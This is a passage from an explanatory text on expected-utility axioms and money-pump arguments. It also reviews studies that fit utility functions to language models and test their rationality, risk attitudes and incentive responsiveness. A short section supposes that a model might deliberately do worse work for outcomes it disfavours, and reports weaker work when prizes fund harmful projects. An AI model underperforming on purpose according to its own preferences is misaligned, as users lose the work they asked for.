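Gustafsson wants to show that rational agents satisfy the axioms, while the coherence argument is about what capable agents will in fact be like. His argument against cyclic preferences requires only one possible situation in which they lead to a loss, however unlikely, because he thinks that whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on luck. He says explicitly that the argument isn't meant to show that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects.

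Levy quotes the philosopher David Lewis making a similar point about Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss. Lewis noted that "there aren't so many sneaky Dutchmen around", and that we can refuse to do business with them. For Lewis, the fault is the contradiction in a person's opinions that makes the loss possible. But if the fault is the contradiction and not the loss, it is less clear why an agent that is good at getting what it wants would have to avoid such contradictions.

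According to Bales, an AI system would gain from making itself immune to money pumps only if someone knew its preferences and was willing and able to exploit them, or if it happened to face the wrong series of choices. A determined exploiter could also lie or use threats, which work on expected-utility maximisers too. Immunity also requires checking a large set of preferences for consistency, which takes a lot of computation, and developers could put the same effort into making the system better at something else.

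Company boards illustrate this. Suppose that, from best to worst, Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. By majority vote, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, so its preferences form a cycle, like the fruit trader's. Firms compete with each other, yet many boards decide by majority vote. Presumably the cycles seldom do much harm, or voting has benefits that make up for it. Bales concludes that we should expect at most some pressure on AI systems to approximate expected-utility maximisers, mainly in situations they are likely to meet.

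Omohundro once watched a bird attack its own reflection in a car bumper every day for a month. He argued that evolution removes such flaws only if they come up often enough, whereas a self-improving system will look for them in advance. This is a reasonable point about circular preferences. But if our trader foresaw that she might end up with A-minus, she could solve the problem either by ranking the egg against the album or by adopting Thornley's rule. The threat of a loss gives her a reason to do one or the other, but no reason to choose the ranking. Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness does succeed if we only want to model how an AI system behaves, though he doesn't argue the point.

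An AI system's preferences also depend on its training, and developers may prefer to leave gaps in them. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* treats such gaps as necessary for safety. It also objects that people who collect data on human preferences, including for language models, tend to make everyone choose between the options. Someone who can't compare the egg with the album has to pick one anyway, and the data then record a preference she doesn't have.

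## Language models with fitted utility functions

Researchers who fit utility functions to language models usually force a choice too. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed each of 23 models two descriptions at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They concluded that language models have coherent value systems, and that more capable models behave more like expected-utility maximisers. Choices between outcomes can be evidence of coherence, but testing for expected-utility maximisation requires choices between lotteries.

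### From answers to utilities

A language model may answer the same question differently the second time. Mazeika and colleagues therefore usually asked each question ten times, swapped the order of the options, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome. They then assumed that an outcome's utility varies at random around an average, following a bell curve. If outcome x has average utility μ(x) and variance σ²(x), the probability that the model chooses x over y is

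P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Suppose a kayak has an average utility of 0 and a horse 1, each with a variance of 0.5. The square root is then 1, so the model should choose the horse with probability Φ(1), or about 84% of the time. If the horse's average were 2, the figure would be about 98%.

A computer searches for the averages and variances that best match the recorded choices. To check the fit, the researchers hold back some pairs and count how often the model chose the outcome with the higher average. This held-out accuracy was higher for larger models. In the largest models, preferences were circular, like the fruit trader's, in fewer than 1% of the triples that Mazeika and colleagues sampled. GPT-4o's utilities changed little when the researchers translated the questions into other languages,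 reworded them, or placed them after long passages of computer code.

Completeness is harder to check this way. For certain pairs, some models pick "A" whichever outcome comes first, so averaging over the two orders gives a 50–50 split. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as the models' way of expressing indifference, and the utilities fit much better after averaging. But the trader with the egg and the album might answer the same way. To distinguish a gap in her preferences from indifference, we would have to add a dollar to the egg and ask again.

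High held-out accuracy is good evidence that a model has a stable ranking, but not of anything more. The check uses only the order of the averages, as with the numbers for the three fruits. The distances between the averages reflect how reliably the model chooses one outcome over another, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern's distances come from choices between lotteries. The two can differ, because an agent might choose a horse over a kayak every time while hardly caring which it gets.

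### Lotteries and averages

Mazeika and colleagues also offered the model lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing, and fitted a separate utility to each one from the model's choices, just as they had for outcomes. They then compared each lottery's utility with the average of its outcomes' utilities. If nothing has a utility of 0 and $100 has a utility of 2, the lottery's utility should be 1. If the fitted utility is 1.3, the error is 0.3.

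The mean error was smaller for models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. This was also true for lotteries without stated probabilities, where the correlation between a model's error and its MMLU score was −0.68. One such lottery is a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028. Its utility should equal the average utility of the various Democrats winning, weighted by their chances.

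So more capable models seem to assign lotteries values closer to their expected utilities. This doesn't show that they satisfy the axioms, because a small mean error can hide violations of independence. The woman in our discussion of Allais, who overweights small probabilities, gives the four gambles values that differ from their expected utilities by only 0.06 on average, yet she violates independence by choosing A and D.

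The test can also fail an agent that satisfies every axiom. The agent's choices between lotteries might imply that the horse's utility is a fifth of the way from the kayak's to a furnished apartment's, while the utilities fitted to how consistently it chooses put the horse halfway. The averages would then be wrong because the fitted utilities are on the wrong scale.

### A prompt for each axiom

Other researchers have tested the axioms one at a time. In an early example, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 budget problems of the kind covered by Afriat's theorem. Mazeika and colleagues cite this work as a sign that models can choose rationally in small tasks, but think a handful of budget problems is too narrow a basis for conclusions about a model's values.

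Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, wrote prompts for all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and let the models answer "A", "B" or "Indifferent":

| Axiom | Example | What counts as a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | $100 today or $105 tomorrow, asked in both orders | The answer changes with the order, or the model says it can't decide |
| Transitivity | Three moral choices, such as lying to save a life, staying silent or telling the truth, compared in pairs | The three answers form a circle |
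| Continuity | $20 for sure, or $30 with probability p and $10 otherwise, for p from 0 to 100% in steps of 5 points | The model switches between the options more than once |
| Independence | $30 or $20, each mixed with a 33% chance of $10 | The mixing reverses the model's preference |

Models that write out their reasoning before they answer met these basic requirements more often than models that answer immediately, across several model families and sizes. Tak and colleagues see no sound basis for using the non-reasoning models in economic settings, since those models often fail even these requirements.

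The prompts for continuity and independence also included an instruction to maximise monetary gain. That instruction creates a correct answer, which a model can find by multiplying and adding, so these two tests measure arithmetic and instruction-following at least as much as preference. The example for independence is also too easy, because anyone who likes money, including people who make Allais's choices, would prefer a 67% chance of $30 to a 67% chance of $20. A model could pass this test and still violate independence as often as the students in Nairobi did.

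Tak and colleagues also gave some tasks without that instruction. Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, switched from a sure sum to a gamble almost exactly where the gamble's average payoff became larger, much as an expected-utility maximiser would if its utility were the amount of money. In other tasks it didn't look like an expected-utility maximiser. It strongly preferred known 50–50 odds to unknown odds, as Ellsberg's choosers do, although a single choice of that kind could also reflect a belief that the unknown odds are bad. When asked to price ordinary objects, it named lower prices for selling them than for buying them, so anyone who could trade at those prices could sell it an object, buy the object back and keep the difference.

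It isn't always clear what the answers express. Tak and colleagues print the reasoning of a larger version, Qwen3-8B, when it had to choose between receiving $20 and receiving $30. The model wrote that it can't receive money and has no preferences, and concluded "Indifferent". It then answered "B", the $30, and a utility function would be fitted only to that answer.

### Risk attitudes from internal scores

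A language model gives a score to each token, or unit of text, that it might write next. At the usual setting, if "A" scores one point higher than "B", the model is about 2.7 times as likely to write "A". *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) treats these scores as utilities. Buchanan and Foster read the scores directly from seven models with public weights and estimated equivalent scores for five commercial models from their repeated answers.

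Fitting a utility function within one prompt is as easy as fitting one to the twitching robot, because any two scores rank A against B. The test is whether the scores stay consistent across prompts. In each prompt the model chose between investment portfolios, described by their expected return and standard deviation (a measure of how much the return varies). Buchanan and Foster used 170 portfolios and ran each test on many combinations of them.

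Every model passed two tests perfectly. They all preferred a portfolio with a higher return and less risk, and their preferences changed gradually as the numbers did. Results for six of the models on other tests were more mixed (1 is a perfect score in the three middle columns):

| Model | Transitivity | Same portfolio offered as both A and B | Odds unaffected by a worse third option | Risk aversion (β) |
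|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 | 0.009 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.994 | 0.088 | 0.824 | 0.011 |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.983 | 0.001 | 0.322 | 0.003 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 | 0.004 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 | 0.007 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 | 0.004 |

A score near 0 in the third column means that the model almost always chose the same letter when both options were identical. Either choice gives the same portfolio, but the pattern shows that position affects the scores. Buchanan and Foster therefore ran the other comparisons in both orders and averaged the results.

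The fourth column is more troubling. Adding a third portfolio that is clearly worse than both A and B shouldn't change the odds of choosing A over B. Economists call this condition the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is different from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition about mixing lotteries. Gemma 4's score of 0.122 is what we would get if the odds changed by a factor of about 15 each time. A model can violate the condition and still rank A above B with or without the third portfolio, so the failure mainly undermines the idea that the utility scores measure *how much* better A is.

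The last column comes from fitting a formula that values a portfolio at μ − β(σ² + μ²), where μ is the expected return in per cent and σ the standard deviation. This is the expected value of a utility function that rises ever more slowly with the return. Suppose a risky portfolio has an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%, and a safer one has 5% and 10%. With Qwen 3's β of 0.003, the risky portfolio is worth 10 − 0.003 × 1,000 = 7 and the safer one about 4.6. With Ministral 3's β of 0.011, they are worth −1 and about 3.6. The formula therefore predicts that Qwen 3 will choose the risky portfolio and Ministral 3 the safer one.

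All twelve models were risk-averse by this measure, and for the seven with public weights the formula accounted for 89 to 98% of the variation in the scores. The fit is good, but Buchanan and Foster assumed expected utility to estimate β. The prompts gave means and standard deviations rather than prizes and probabilities, so they couldn't reveal a violation of independence like Allais's.

Buchanan and Foster then trained two copies of Llama 3.1 (8B) to have β values of 0.0001 and 0.0045. On portfolio pairs that the copies hadn't seen in training, the estimates were 0.00009 and 0.00456. Both copies were highly consistent, with transitivity scores of 1.000 and 0.958, although one was barely averse to risk and the other considerably so. Models can therefore pass such tests and still differ in their attitude to risk, just as the walkers in the umbrella example could satisfy the axioms and still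 make different choices.

### Prizes for good work

All these tests compare a model's choices with its other choices of the same kind. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether fitted utilities also predict how well a model does its work.

They first fitted utilities to seven models, using Mazeika and colleagues' method and four groups of outcomes. Three groups were about saving some number of people of a given religion, people of a given nationality, or animals of a given species, and the fourth was about US policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. Some of those choices were easy to predict, since the models nearly always preferred saving a thousand people to saving one. But the utilities still predicted 92.1% of held-out choices between policies, where there are no numbers to compare.

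Each model then entered writing competitions in which it wrote an essay, a summary of a grant proposal, a report on a technical failure or a translation from Chinese. In the prompt, Zhou and Ackerman promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. They ran each task once with an outcome from the top third of the model's ranking and once with an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which text was better without seeing the promise.

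The judges compared 8,400 pairs and reached no verdict on more than half, which left 3,865. Zhou and Ackerman compared other pairs of prompts in the same way:

| First prompt | Second prompt | Share won by the first, without ties | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-utility outcome | Low-utility outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| High-utility outcome | Treatment at a children's hospital | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |
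| Request for a strong effort | No such request | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist" (or translator, etc.) | "You are a skilled essayist" (or translator, etc.) | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

Promising preferred outcomes made no detectable difference. The interval is consistent with a small effect, but one much smaller than the effect of asking for more effort. Larger gaps in utility didn't reliably help either, and letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference. On a set of programming problems, the models solved 57.7% with a high-utility promise, 59.5% with a low-utility one and 57.3% with none.

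### Why the promises might not have worked

An expected-utility maximiser could produce the result in the first row. If extra effort doesn't lower its utility, it will do its best for any outcome it prefers to losing. Saving one stranger is near the bottom of several models' rankings, but it is presumably better than saving nobody. We can't check this from the fitted utilities, because their zero is arbitrary.

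However, asking the models to try harder clearly helped in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, so in those cases they hadn't already been doing their best. There are also some low-ranked policies that a model might well prefer not to fund at all. Five of the seven models put a nationwide ban on abortion among their last three. A maximiser that preferred no new policy to the ban should try to lose when working for it, but a larger gap in utility didn't reliably predict better work for the preferred policy.

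Perhaps the models didn't believe the promises. Zhou and Ackerman didn't check this directly, and a model that has read about many imaginary sponsors has little reason to think this one will pay. They note that the models did worse work when the prize would fund something harmful, and take this as evidence that the models respond to what a prize would fund. This shows that the models don't ignore the sentence about the prize. But training has taught them to avoid helping with harmful projects, so mentioning one could make them hold back whether or not they expect anyone to fund it. The models may therefore have disbelieved the promises and still have real preferences over the outcomes.

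Writing quality may also be the wrong thing to measure. A person who badly wants a prize works harder on an essay, but developers train language models to do a task well regardless of what depends on it. The request for effort may have worked by changing the task, since it made the texts longer and their vocabulary rarer, and the judges tended to prefer such texts. If so, a model may have no habit of adjusting its writing to get an outcome, but its preferences might still affect other behaviour.

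Zhou and Ackerman prefer a simpler reading, in which the utilities describe how a model answers questions about which outcome is better, and the answers need not come from the kind of desire that moves an animal to act. Economists who treat utility as a summary of choices would accept this, as we saw with Holmes and Moriarty. This reading seems the most likely for these models and tasks because it explains both the 94.4% and the 51.2% without further assumptions. Zhou and Ackerman accept that preferences might still influence behaviour in other settings, and they did not test the most advanced models because of the cost.

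### From one setting to another

According to Zhou and Ackerman, Slama and colleagues (2026) found that models' preferences predicted which donations they recommended and which requests they refused, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. This makes sense because the original question was which outcome is better, and advice about a donation is much closer to that than an essay on an unrelated topic is.

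Mazeika and colleagues found a similar link when models answered in their own words. For example, they asked which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, while Llama 3.1 (8B) did so 36.6% of the time. Even a model's answer to a direct question can differ from its fitted utilities. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, but it may deny valuing one country's people more if asked outright.

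A language model's attitude to risk can change completely with its instructions. When Tak and colleagues told models to pretend they felt mild fear, the models never gambled, however good the odds. A risk attitude measured without that instruction would have been useless for predicting these choices.

There is also some evidence that different kinds of behaviour share a cause. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) had the model Gemma 2 (9B) make 3,000 choices between gambles, and used the choices to find a pattern in its internal activity that correlated with the gambles it preferred. Adding this pattern to the model's activity made the model take more risks, and subtracting it made the model take fewer, for instance when choosing between $3,000 for sure and an 80% chance of $4,000. Adding or subtracting the pattern also changed how risky the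 model rated real-life acts such as cheating on an exam, and how it wrote about risk.

This is better evidence of something like a general attitude to risk than any fit to choices alone. But Zhu and colleagues changed the model's activity from outside, and the pattern worked best at a different depth in the network for the ratings than for the gambles. The experiment doesn't show that an unaltered model that avoids gambles will also rate cheating on an exam as riskier than other models do.
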